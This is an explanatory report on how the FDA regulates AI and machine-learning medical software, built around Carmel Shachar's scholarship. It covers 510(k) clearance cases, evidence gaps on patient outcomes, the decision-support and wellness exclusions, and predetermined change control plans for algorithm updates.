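# Carmel Shachar on FDA oversight of adaptive and machine-learning medical software

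## How the FDA reviews medical software before sale

Carmel Shachar is a health law scholar at Harvard Law School who writes about how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, including programs that learn from data. Shachar was executive director of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law and bioethics, from 2017 to 2023, and has been faculty director of the Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation since 2023. Earlier, as an associate at the law firm Ropes & Gray, Shachar worked for a time on loan at a large medical device company, negotiating sales contracts and checking marketing materials for legal risk. Most of Shachar's work on device software is co-written, and three articles from 2022 are the most relevant here. The first, with David Simon and I. Glenn Cohen, is about the line between wellness products and devices. The second, with Sara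 Gerke and others, is about when an app update counts as a significant change. The third, with Walker Morrell and Anthony Weiss, is about what regulators of autonomous AI can learn from the oversight of nurse practitioners. A 2025 article, also co-written, proposes licensing clinical AI. Shachar also co-edited *The Future of Medical Device Regulation* (2022) and co-wrote its introduction, but the arguments in each chapter are those of whoever wrote it.

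### What counts as a device, and the routes to market

The FDA's power over a program depends on what the program is for. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Congress removed several kinds of software from this definition in 2016. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) give the example of a tool that transcribes a doctor's notes in *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center. The tool probably falls outside the FDA's authority if it only transcribes, but if it also suggests diagnoses, that function may be a device. Software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device is called software as a medical device, or SaMD.

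Congress wrote the basic scheme in 1976 with physical objects in mind, and the FDA stretched it to cover standalone software in a 1987 draft policy. Vincent Brannigan, a University of Maryland professor, had already questioned the fit in 1986, telling a House committee that FDA staff seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan", according to Kim's (2026) law review article, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*.

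The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, which need only meet the general controls that apply to every device, including registration, adverse event reporting and manufacturing quality rules. Class II covers moderate-risk devices and in principle adds special controls for each type of device, but Kim found that the five largest categories of AI device, which hold nearly half of those on the market, have no special controls relevant to machine learning. Class III covers life-sustaining and other high-risk devices. Of the 1,247 AI devices Kim counted, 16 were in Class III and nearly all the rest were in Class II. A device's class depends mainly on its purpose and the condition it addresses, and very little on how it works, so a program that analyzes snoring and one that assesses a stroke in its first hours are both in Class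 II.

A Class III device needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most Class II devices need only 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Products of low or moderate risk that have no predicate can use De Novo classification. A successful De Novo request creates a new device type, and later products can cite the first one as their predicate. Viz.ai's stroke-alert software was authorized this way, and the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *FDA clears Viz.ai's stroke detection software* that the decision opened the 510(k) route to later triage programs with the same imaging use.

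Of the 1,247 devices Kim examined, 1,195 (96%) went through the 510(k) pathway. The total has since grown to about 1,450, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The Service found no sign that the FDA had yet authorized a device built on generative AI.

### One program's path through 510(k)

NeuroICH, from the Texas company Neurocareai, is a typical case. The program receives head CT scans from a hospital and checks them for bleeding inside the skull, using a deep-learning algorithm trained on example images. When it detects a suspected bleed, it sends an alert and a preview image to a specialist's phone. It does not change the radiologist's reading queue, and under its stated indications clinicians should not rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis. The FDA received the application on June 14, 2024 and cleared the program on November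 7.

The company chose Viz ICH, an earlier Viz.ai program that does the same job, as its predicate. Much of the public summary that accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2024) is a table comparing the two products. Both use AI to analyze the same kind of scan of the same body part for the same intended user, and neither marks the suspicious spot on the image. The company also reported a test on 376 stored scans, using the judgments of three board-certified neurologists as the correct answers. About 36% of the scans showed a bleed. NeuroICH detected 94.8% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly identified 92.5% of the scans without one (its specificity). Both results exceeded the preset goal of 80%, as did the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals, 89.7% and 88.5%.

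Other evidence in the file is weaker. The company reported results by scanner model, but some models contributed so few scans that their results are almost uninformative. On one Siemens machine, sensitivity was 50%, with an interval from 9% to 91%. NeuroICH took an average of 0.37 minutes to send its alert, compared with 18.3 minutes for a radiologist to open a scan in ordinary practice. The company took the radiologist figure from the literature and from Viz ICH, and did not time radiologists on the scans in its own test.

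Clearance on this evidence shows that the program sorts stored scans about as accurately as a rival already on sale. The summary does not measure whether patients get treated sooner or survive more often. Sandalow and colleagues make the general point that 510(k) clearance implies only that a device meets the statutory standard relative to its predicate, not that its clinical benefit has been validated. A hospital also cannot work out how many alerts will be right from the headline accuracy figures alone, because that depends on how common bleeds are among its patients. With bleeds in 36% of scans, as in the company's test, NeuroICH's error rates imply that about 88% of alerts are correct. If only 10% of scans show a bleed, the same error rates imply that about 59% are correct.

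Some makers submit more evidence than others. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which the FDA (2025) cleared about two months after receiving the application, used an earlier version of the same program as its predicate. The company ran two studies on stored scans and also compared the program with radiologists at spotting blocked arteries on plain CT. The radiologists found 48% of the blockages, and the program's sensitivity was about 20 percentage points higher. Blockages are hard to spot on plain CT, however, and the program's instructions still call for angiography in every case. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) reports that makers of 22.8% of the devices in that specialty reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to a predicate, while makers of 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial.

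### The 2022 critique and the evidence since

Shachar's fullest statement on premarket review is *Volume Introduction*, the opening chapter of the 2022 volume, written with Cohen, Minssen, W. Nicholson Price II and Christopher Robertson. They observe that regulators have historically required less of devices than of drugs. They acknowledge that this gets new devices to patients sooner, but point to high-profile recalls, such as those of vaginal mesh, and to reports from around the world of nearly two million injuries and more than 80,000 deaths linked to faulty devices. They also cite a 2011 critique of 510(k) by the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, to support the need for more review and surveillance after sale.

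The chapter leaves open whether the FDA should follow the Institute's recommendation to use 510(k) less, and what should replace it. Later in the book, Kerstin Vokinger, Thomas Hwang and Aaron Kesselheim give a firmer answer, calling for significant evidence of safety and effectiveness before AI software reaches the market, but Shachar did not coauthor that proposal. The injury and death figures cover medical devices of every kind, so they are a reason to worry about device regulation in general but weak evidence about software.

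*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, provides better evidence on software. It covers every AI device the FDA had authorized up to December 5, 2025. The team searched PubMed, the index of medical papers, for each device's name together with terms such as mortality and readmission. They also used a program to extract registration numbers for ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry of trials, from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, and then looked for publications from those trials.

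Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function; 28 of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and a quarter enrolled fewer than 100 people.

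The paper's title claims more than its method supports. A trial enters the main count only if its registration number appears in an FDA summary that the program could read, so the count might well miss a study that a hospital began after clearance. The paper acknowledges that it may have missed unregistered studies and makers' unpublished ones, so three is best read as the number this search could find. Its own table also lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. Because the review had no comparison group of devices without AI, it cannot show that AI devices are worse tested than other devices that take the same route.

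Still, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found much the same using a different method, a review of the decision summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Six summaries included data from a randomized trial and three included patient outcomes. Nearly half omitted the type of study the maker had done, and 95.5% omitted the demographics of the people studied. A maker may have given the FDA more than the public summary shows, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has to rely on what is public.

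The two studies partly support the concern in the 2022 introduction. They show that 510(k) lets software onto the market with very little public evidence about patients' health, but not that the software is doing harm. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose providing that evidence in stages, with testing on diverse stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. They note that the maker may have replaced the version under test by the time a large trial ends.

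### Whether equivalence suits machine learning

Kim objects to more than a shortage of trials. Under the statute, a device is substantially equivalent to a predicate only if it has the same intended use and meets one of two further conditions. It must either have the same technological characteristics as the predicate, or have different ones but be as safe and effective and not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

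Kim argues that the first way makes sense for a catheter, because its shape and material largely determine what it does. A machine-learning model's behavior comes from training, and two models with identical designs can behave differently after training. In one experiment Kim cites, researchers retrained a language model several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Similar design is therefore weak evidence that two models will perform similarly.

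The second way should catch such cases, but Kim thinks the FDA applies it too generously. WRDensity, a program cleared in 2020 that uses AI to assess breast density, rests on a chain of predicates that Kim traced back to 1991. Many of those predicates had no AI. The FDA may request data to decide whether a new device is equivalent, but by law it may request only what is necessary and must consider the least burdensome means. Kim also points to a 2022 review of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology, 70 of which did worse on data from outside their development sets. The drop was five percent or less for about half the systems and more than 20 percent for a few.

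Kim overstates some of this, describing 510(k) as having no testing requirements, clinical or otherwise. The makers of NeuroICH and Brainomix both tested their programs on hundreds of scans against targets set beforehand. Kim's more modest proposal is still sound, however. It would let an AI device claim a predicate only after matching or beating that predicate on recent data that wasn't used to train the device. NeuroICH's summary compares the program's accuracy with Viz ICH's earlier results, but doesn't describe running both on the same scans. If one set of scans was easier, the comparison could mislead, and Kim's rule would remove that doubt without requiring a full clinical trial. Kim's larger proposals are to regulate medical AI as a drug or to create a new center for it within the FDA.

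The case for lighter review is that delay can also harm patients. The FDA has argued that collecting less data before sale and relying more on controls afterward can improve patients' access to safe and effective devices. It also counts a patient's inability to get a potentially life-saving treatment as a safety concern. Sandalow and colleagues, who spoke with developers, report that some makers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorization. If a stroke program finds blockages that radiologists miss, some patients will go without it during a year-long trial.

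The argument assumes that the device helps, though the outcome trials that would establish this are missing, and that the FDA will notice after sale when a device does not help. It is strongest for a program like Brainomix's, whose maker at least compared it with the doctors it assists, and weakest for one that reached the market only because it resembled an existing device. Policy has nonetheless been moving toward less review. The Congressional Research Service reports that the law already allows the FDA to exempt types of Class II devices from 510(k) review, and that such exemptions had been under consideration for several kinds of AI radiology software.

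## Software that escapes FDA review: decision support and wellness products

Premarket review covers only software that is legally a device and that the FDA chooses to regulate as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed the definition of a device to exclude software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle and some clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. For some other products, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning it considers them devices but does not enforce the requirements. Enforcement discretion gives makers less security than a statutory exclusion because the FDA can withdraw it by revising a guidance document.

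*Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* (Simon, Evans and colleagues, 2022), which Shachar co-wrote, describes a hypothetical smart speaker, sold in 2030, that helps show which software FDA review covers. Maggie buys it for Janice, her 77-year-old mother, who lives alone in another city. The speaker's software looks for early signs of cognitive impairment in how Janice talks and uses the device. It alerts Maggie to changes and produces a "speech report" comparing Janice's speech with her past speech and with other users'. Maggie takes the report to Janice's doctor, who refers Janice to a neurologist.

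A company could sell this software to families as a way either to track mental acuity or to detect dementia, or it could sell it to doctors as decision support. The legal treatment differs in each case, even though the code might be nearly identical.

### The four criteria for decision support

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Cures Act added, excludes decision support software from the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

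1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements of the body.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
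4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The version of the speech monitor sold to doctors fails the first criterion. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives the example of a program that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences. The FDA considers this program a device because it analyzes a signal or pattern, which fails the first criterion, and gives a specific diagnosis, which fails the third. Simon, Evans and colleagues do not discuss selling the monitor to doctors, but a program that analyzes speech for signs of dementia is hard to distinguish from the FDA's example.

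The version sold to families to detect dementia is also a device. Its maker intends it to diagnose a disease, and the decision support exclusion does not apply because its third criterion requires a professional user. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although under its other policies it may decline to enforce the device requirements. A dementia detector would ordinarily need authorization before sale.

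A company could try to keep the doctors' version out of FDA review by removing the microphone. If the software used only a doctor's notes and the written results of memory tests, it might meet the first criterion, leaving the fourth as the main obstacle.

### Why opaque models struggle with the fourth criterion

Barbara Evans and Frank Pasquale explain the reason for this criterion in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* (2022), a chapter in the volume Shachar co-edited. If doctors can understand and challenge a software recommendation, Congress treats its safe use as a matter of medical practice, which states and the profession oversee. If they can't, they have no way to catch a bad recommendation, so the FDA is responsible for oversight.

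Software that applies a published guideline meets the criterion fairly easily, since the doctor can read the guideline and check whether the patient fits it. A machine-learning model may have no such rule for the doctor to read, because its output comes from numerical weights fitted to past cases. From a description of the model's training, a doctor can learn how often it is right in general, but not why it gave its answer for a particular patient.

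In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and discloses its purpose, its intended users and a summary of its performance. The FDA still considers it a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not show which variables most influenced each recommendation. Better documentation would fix the first two problems. The third is harder to fix because methods for estimating which inputs influenced a complex model's output give approximations, which a doctor may be unable to check.

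The FDA does not rule out machine learning. It lists AI techniques among the approaches a maker may summarize for doctors, and it accepts other ways of meeting the criterion. But it has no clear test for whether software meets it. Evans and Pasquale suggested that the agency could either describe the features that make an algorithm explainable or have physicians use the software and ask whether they understood its reasoning. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA moves only slightly toward the second option, noting that some developers may need to test usability.

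### The FDA's changing interpretation, 2017 to 2026

The FDA issued its first draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, in December 2017. It covered software for both patients and professionals. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance on CDS Software*, it also included a middle group of software that might count as devices but that the FDA would choose not to regulate. Evans and Pasquale thought this draft assumed that the FDA could regulate every system that learns from patient data. In its September 2019 draft, the FDA acknowledged that explainability was the issue for such systems but set no standard for it. It also sorted software by risk, which some in the industry said the statute did not allow.

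The final guidance of September 2022 dropped the risk-based policy and, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), significantly narrowed the exemption. The FDA now considered software a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single answer instead of a list of options. The agency was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

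On January 6, 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance without first asking for public comment. It reissued the new version on January 29 with a small correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the 2022 and 2026 texts criterion by criterion. The main differences are these:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information the software may use | Information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Clinicians need not commonly discuss it, but accepted sources must support its relevance |
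| A single recommendation | Device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Device | Enforcement discretion in some cases |
| Support for urgent decisions | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Explanation for the doctor | Detailed description of the algorithm and its data | Much the same list, but at a level of detail suited to the user |

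The FDA also clarified that occasional measurements, such as blood pressure readings taken at separate appointments, do not usually count as a "pattern" under the first criterion.

The FDA's treatment of risk scores shows how narrow its new leniency is. The FDA will leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains under FDA oversight because it fails the fourth criterion, as the FDA's Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. It also remains under oversight if it uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. The FDA does not say how far ahead a program must predict to avoid oversight. In another example, it will leave alone a program that estimates the risk of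 death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, so the status of a program that predicts a few weeks ahead is unclear.

### What a wellness product may now do

The speech monitor sold to track mental acuity comes under a different rule. The Cures Act excludes software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's policy, *General Wellness* (2026), is broader and includes hardware. Under this policy, the agency does not intend to examine a product if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to safety. Such products need no clearance, and the FDA does not enforce its rules on manufacturing quality or adverse event reporting for them.

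The FDA's list of wellness purposes includes mental acuity, alongside sleep, fitness and stress. Simon, Evans and colleagues suggest that a company could describe its monitor as tracking speech patterns to make users aware of their mental acuity. This description would probably qualify, but it isn't certain to, because the FDA's own examples are claims to *improve* mental acuity. The company would also have to stop advertising that the monitor detects early cognitive impairment, because that is a medical purpose.

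A speech monitor would probably pass the FDA's test for low risk. The FDA asks whether a product is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether its technology could endanger people without specific controls, as lasers and radiation can. None of these applies to a microphone. The danger is that the monitor's conclusions could be wrong. Simon, Evans and colleagues point out that a program trained on people aged 60 to 70 might misjudge someone older, or mistake poor hearing for confusion. They add that such inferences could influence a decision to seek guardianship, which can take away a person's right to vote, manage property or choose where to live.

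The 2026 revision kept the definition of a wellness product but let many more products meet it. In an earlier warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, the FDA had said that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It now accepts non-invasive estimates of blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose and similar measures as wellness features if the maker intends them solely for wellness and validates any values that resemble clinical ones. The maker also must not offer them as a substitute for an authorized device or use them to guide treatment. A glucose sensor with tiny needles still does not qualify because it pierces the skin.

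A wellness product may also suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading falls outside the range suitable for wellness use. The notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold, and the product must not provide ongoing alerts for managing a disease. Under these limits, the speaker could tell Maggie that an evaluation might help Janice, but could not mention dementia. Gonzalez and Newberger expect such unexplained advice to confuse people. They also find the guidance inconsistent because it allows validated clinical values in one place and forbids diagnostic thresholds in another.

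The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* also notes that the revision does not specifically address products that use AI. A company selling AI analysis of a wearable's readings may not know whether the policy covers its product.

### "Skating the line"

Shachar's main work on the boundary between wellness products and medical devices is the article by Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2022), *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices*. They describe a strategy in which a company first sells a product for wellness, collects data and customers, and may later seek FDA authorization for a medical version. Companies stay on the wellness side through their choice of claims, features and disclaimers. Simon and colleagues use "skating the line" as a neutral description and say they have no inside knowledge of any company's intentions.

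Happify sold a wellness app offering activities to "build essential skills for life". It also used another platform, which the FDA had not cleared, to attract people with particular medical conditions. When the FDA relaxed its rules for psychiatric software during the COVID-19 pandemic, the company drew on its existing users and data to launch Ensemble, a prescription program for depression and anxiety disorders, while keeping its wellness business.

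SeizAlarm was closer to the boundary of FDA review. This phone app detects seizure-like movement or, with an Apple Watch, an unusual heart rate, and notifies the user's emergency contacts. Its maker says nobody should use it for diagnosis. That disclaimer looks weak under the 2026 guidance, because products that take body measurements and refer to specific clinical conditions don't qualify as wellness products.

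Simon, Shachar and Cohen see benefits in leaving room for this strategy. A company that avoids the cost of FDA review can afford more failed experiments, and data from ordinary users can improve the product and support a later application. Small companies gain most, because Apple and Google can pay for regulatory work that startups can't afford. Patients may also gain if a wellness app they had to pay for becomes a device that insurance covers.

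The main drawback is that more unsafe or ineffective products reach the market than if the FDA reviewed them all. The authors infer this from how the rules work rather than measuring it. They also worry that a product can change gradually, as when a seizure diary gains a detection algorithm and then automatic alerts. No single update may be large enough to turn it into a device, so the FDA may be unable to act until most of the danger has arisen. Companies can also keep valuable health data from rivals and researchers, and HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, generally does not apply to them.

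Their recommendations are cautious, and they do not say how much regulation would be best, though they warn that too much would destroy the benefits. They would have the FDA concentrate on the riskiest wellness products and consider monitoring startups that expect to seek authorization later, without fully reviewing them. The agency could reward companies for declaring that plan early, perhaps with more freedom in marketing, and could permit some marketing only if companies give users access to their data. It could also coordinate with the Federal Trade Commission on competition.

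Shachar was more direct about consumers in *Regulating the Future of Precision Medicine*, a fall 2022 interview in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, saying that some products do not need to be medical devices but that the distinction can be "a little deceiving". People who buy something that counts coughs or tracks heart rate may assume it comes with guarantees of safety and effectiveness that a wellness product lacks, and Maggie could easily assume the same about the speaker.

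Shachar does not appear to have published a separate analysis of the four decision support criteria. In the same interview, Shachar raised the possibility of requiring any algorithm used in clinical decisions to pass a regulatory review for bias, perhaps at the FDA. The FDA could not use its device authority to impose such a review on software that meets all four criteria unless the government used a narrow exception for serious health risks or Congress changed the law.

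### Has the FDA claimed too much authority?

Other critics think the FDA already regulates too much. In *Legal expert* (Al-Faruque, 2022), Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, argued that the 2022 guidance contradicted the Cures Act. He said Congress exempted software that provides "recommendations" without requiring them to be vague or come as a list. He also said Congress did not limit medical information to what doctors already discuss, and that such a limit would stop machine-learning developers from using new kinds of data to improve accuracy. Jeffrey Senger, a former acting chief counsel of the FDA, agreed that the Act contains no rule about urgent decisions, but welcomed the guidance's clearer definition of a signal.

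The 2026 revision grants much of what Thompson wanted in practice but accepts little of the legal argument. A program that offers one suitable recommendation can now often be sold without review, though the FDA still says it fails the third criterion. Data of unproven relevance still count against a product. The FDA's position on urgent decisions is stronger than before because it now rests mainly on the fourth criterion, which requires that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor with seconds to act can hardly do that, whether or not Congress mentioned urgency.

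Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, warned in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that the 2022 guidance could make AI a device simply because it combined many kinds of patient data. Adding such AI to an electronic medical record system might then make the whole system a device, and companies would leave out useful features to avoid this. Gottlieb cited a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than physicians, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He attributed this partly to physicians having to open it separately from the record. That is plausible, but the study did not test a built-in version.

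The fear about whole record systems seems overstated, since the FDA's stated approach to products with several functions is to assess the functions that are devices. The revision helps on the narrower point. The FDA will now leave alone software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, or from a radiologist's written findings, provided a clinician reviews it. Software that reads the scan itself or sounds an alarm for sepsis remains a device. Gottlieb wanted regulation to depend on how software presents its analysis to clinicians, with checks on its performance after sale, but the FDA still considers the source of the data as well.

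In *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*, Craven (2026) reports the view of Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the medical journal *JAMA*. Curfman argues that low-risk wellness software is not a device under current law and that the FDA must respect that limit and reserve strict rules for cases where the public clearly needs protection. The January revision is consistent with this view, and it is more lenient toward hardware than the Cures Act's software exclusion requires.

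Curfman's point also limits what the FDA could do with the recommendations in "Skating the line". The agency can trade marketing freedom for data access only with a company that needs something from it, and the maker of a pure wellness app may need nothing. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, wants products that give individual health assessments to meet higher standards of evidence, with independent validation and clearer labels. He acknowledges that lawmakers may first have to give the FDA more power.

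## Changing an algorithm after clearance

The FDA clears one version of a program, but its maker will eventually want to sell another. How hard this is to regulate depends partly on the kind of algorithm. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker changes it, while an adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new data in use, so the same scan might trigger an alert in June but not in December. Kerstin Vokinger, Thomas Hwang and Aaron Kesselheim treat these as the ends of a spectrum in *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022), their chapter in the volume Shachar co-edited.

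A locked model can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it, which is called performance drift. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) attributes drift to changes in medical practice and in the patients a hospital sees. New diseases can cause it too. An adaptive model might adjust to such changes, but it can also become different from the version the FDA reviewed. Its own influence may affect what it learns, since doctors make different decisions once they come to trust or distrust a program, and those decisions become part of the data.

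So far makers have mostly accepted the risk of drift. According to *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, AI devices on the market generally stay locked after authorization. The main issue in practice is therefore how much a maker may change between locked versions without asking the FDA again.

### When a change needs a new submission

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The FDA sets out both rules in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

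The maker initially decides whether a change needs a new FDA submission by assessing the change's risks. If it doesn't need one, the maker records the change and the reasoning in its own files and releases the update. A submission is clearly unnecessary for correcting a typo on a menu but necessary for turning a triage program into a diagnostic one. Retraining is harder to classify because it may change the model's numerical weights but not its code, and nobody can tell from looking at the weights which patients will get a different answer.

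Getting FDA clearance for every retrained version would be slow. The agency took almost five months to clear NeuroICH, the brain-bleed program described earlier. At that pace, a company that retrained its model every three months would finish the next version before the FDA had cleared the previous one.

### The 2019 proposal

The FDA's answer was to review some changes before the maker makes them. It proposed this in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, after trying something similar with several genetic sequencing tests.

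The FDA sorted modifications into three overlapping types: improvements to the algorithm's performance, changes to its inputs (such as accepting scans from another brand of scanner), and changes to its intended use. The last type included giving the output more weight in a doctor's decision and offering the program to new groups of patients.

The maker would first show that it followed good machine-learning practice, such as keeping training data separate from test data. It could then file two documents with its application for the original device. The "SaMD Pre-Specifications" would describe the changes the maker expected to make, defining a "region of potential changes" around the original product. The "Algorithm Change Protocol" would describe how the maker would collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.

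Once the device was on the market, the maker would check each proposed change against both documents. If the change fell within them, the maker could release it and would only need to document it. If the change fell outside them but kept the same intended use, the FDA might conduct a "focused review" of a revised plan. A change beyond the authorized intended use would need a new submission.

Under the last part of the scheme, the FDA expected makers to track how their software performed in real use, report periodically on updates and performance, and tell users what had changed. How often they reported would depend on the device's risk, the number and type of changes, and how mature the algorithm was.

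The proposal was fairly permissive about changes to intended use. Under a suitable protocol, a program that identified early signs of a disease might become an aid to definitive diagnosis of that disease. A maker might also plan to extend a program to patients for whom it had lacked evidence, if the protocol explained how the maker would gather that evidence. But a program that used skin images to manage healing scars could not become a melanoma detector, because the risk to patients would be far greater.

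Vokinger, Hwang and Kesselheim were more cautious about changes to intended use, and suggested a new review if software went from aiding diagnosis to making a definitive one. They were more permissive about ordinary improvements. They wanted the FDA and manufacturers to agree on a list of changes that would fall within a "safe harbor" and not necessarily need premarket review, instead of leaving each manufacturer to negotiate its own plan.

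### From proposal to law

In an action plan dated January 12, 2021, the FDA committed to developing the 2019 framework further. It had already begun authorizing individual plans for algorithm changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a law firm's briefing on generative AI, dates the first of these to 2020, before Congress had specifically provided for them.

On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with a device, the maker needs no new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement for a change consistent with that plan. The FDA may require the plan to include labeling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended. The agency published draft guidance on PCCPs in April 2023, finalized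 it in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025 as the current version.

A plan has three parts:

- The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends, with the performance it expects of them. It corresponds to the 2019 pre-specifications.
- The Modification Protocol sets out how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results a new version must achieve before release, and corresponds to the 2019 change protocol.
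- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the testing will control the risks. The 2019 proposal had no separate document for this.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and must be satisfied with each modification the plan proposes. The guidance covers both changes engineers make by hand and changes the software makes automatically, so a maker could in principle seek authorization for an adaptive algorithm. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

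The FDA has become less permissive about intended use since 2019. The insurer Medmarc explains in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that the agency's policy for AI largely mirrors its draft policy for other devices, under which a plan generally should not change the intended use or the indications for use. There are narrow exceptions. For example, the maker of a Class III device may use a plan to name a subgroup of patients within a population the device already covers. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators coordinate their rules, also assumes in its 2026 guidance that the intended use will stay the same.

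### A worked example

Suppose the FDA clears a program that detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 90% (an invented figure). The company's plan allows it to retrain the program on X-rays from additional hospitals. Before release, each new version must pass a test on X-rays that the company did not use for training.

The company retrains the program once and sensitivity rises to 91%. The plan describes this change and the new version passes the test, so the company can release it without a new submission. It records what it did and updates the labeling.

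The company then wants to sell the program for use on children. The FDA cleared it for adults and the plan doesn't mention children, so the company needs to make a new submission, even if the program finds 93% of children's collapsed lungs in the company's own tests. The FDA has not considered whether those tests were adequate or whether the program raises other risks in children.

Suppose instead that the company makes five updates to the original version, and each is one point worse than the last. The company would be unlikely to intend this, but it might accept a small loss of sensitivity in return for fewer false alarms.

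| Version | Sensitivity | Points below previous version | Points below cleared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 90% | n/a | n/a |
| Update 1 | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Update 2 | 88% | 1 | 2 |
| Update 3 | 87% | 1 | 3 |
| Update 4 | 86% | 1 | 4 |
| Update 5 | 85% | 1 | 5 |

If the plan lets each new version be up to two points worse than the previous one, all five updates pass, and the program ends up missing 150 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung instead of 100. If the plan instead measures the two-point limit from the version the FDA cleared, the third update fails and the company has to stop.

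Feng calls this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from clinical trials. Ordinary testing can easily miss it. With 400 collapsed lungs in the test set, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 90% extends about three points either way, so a one-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance.

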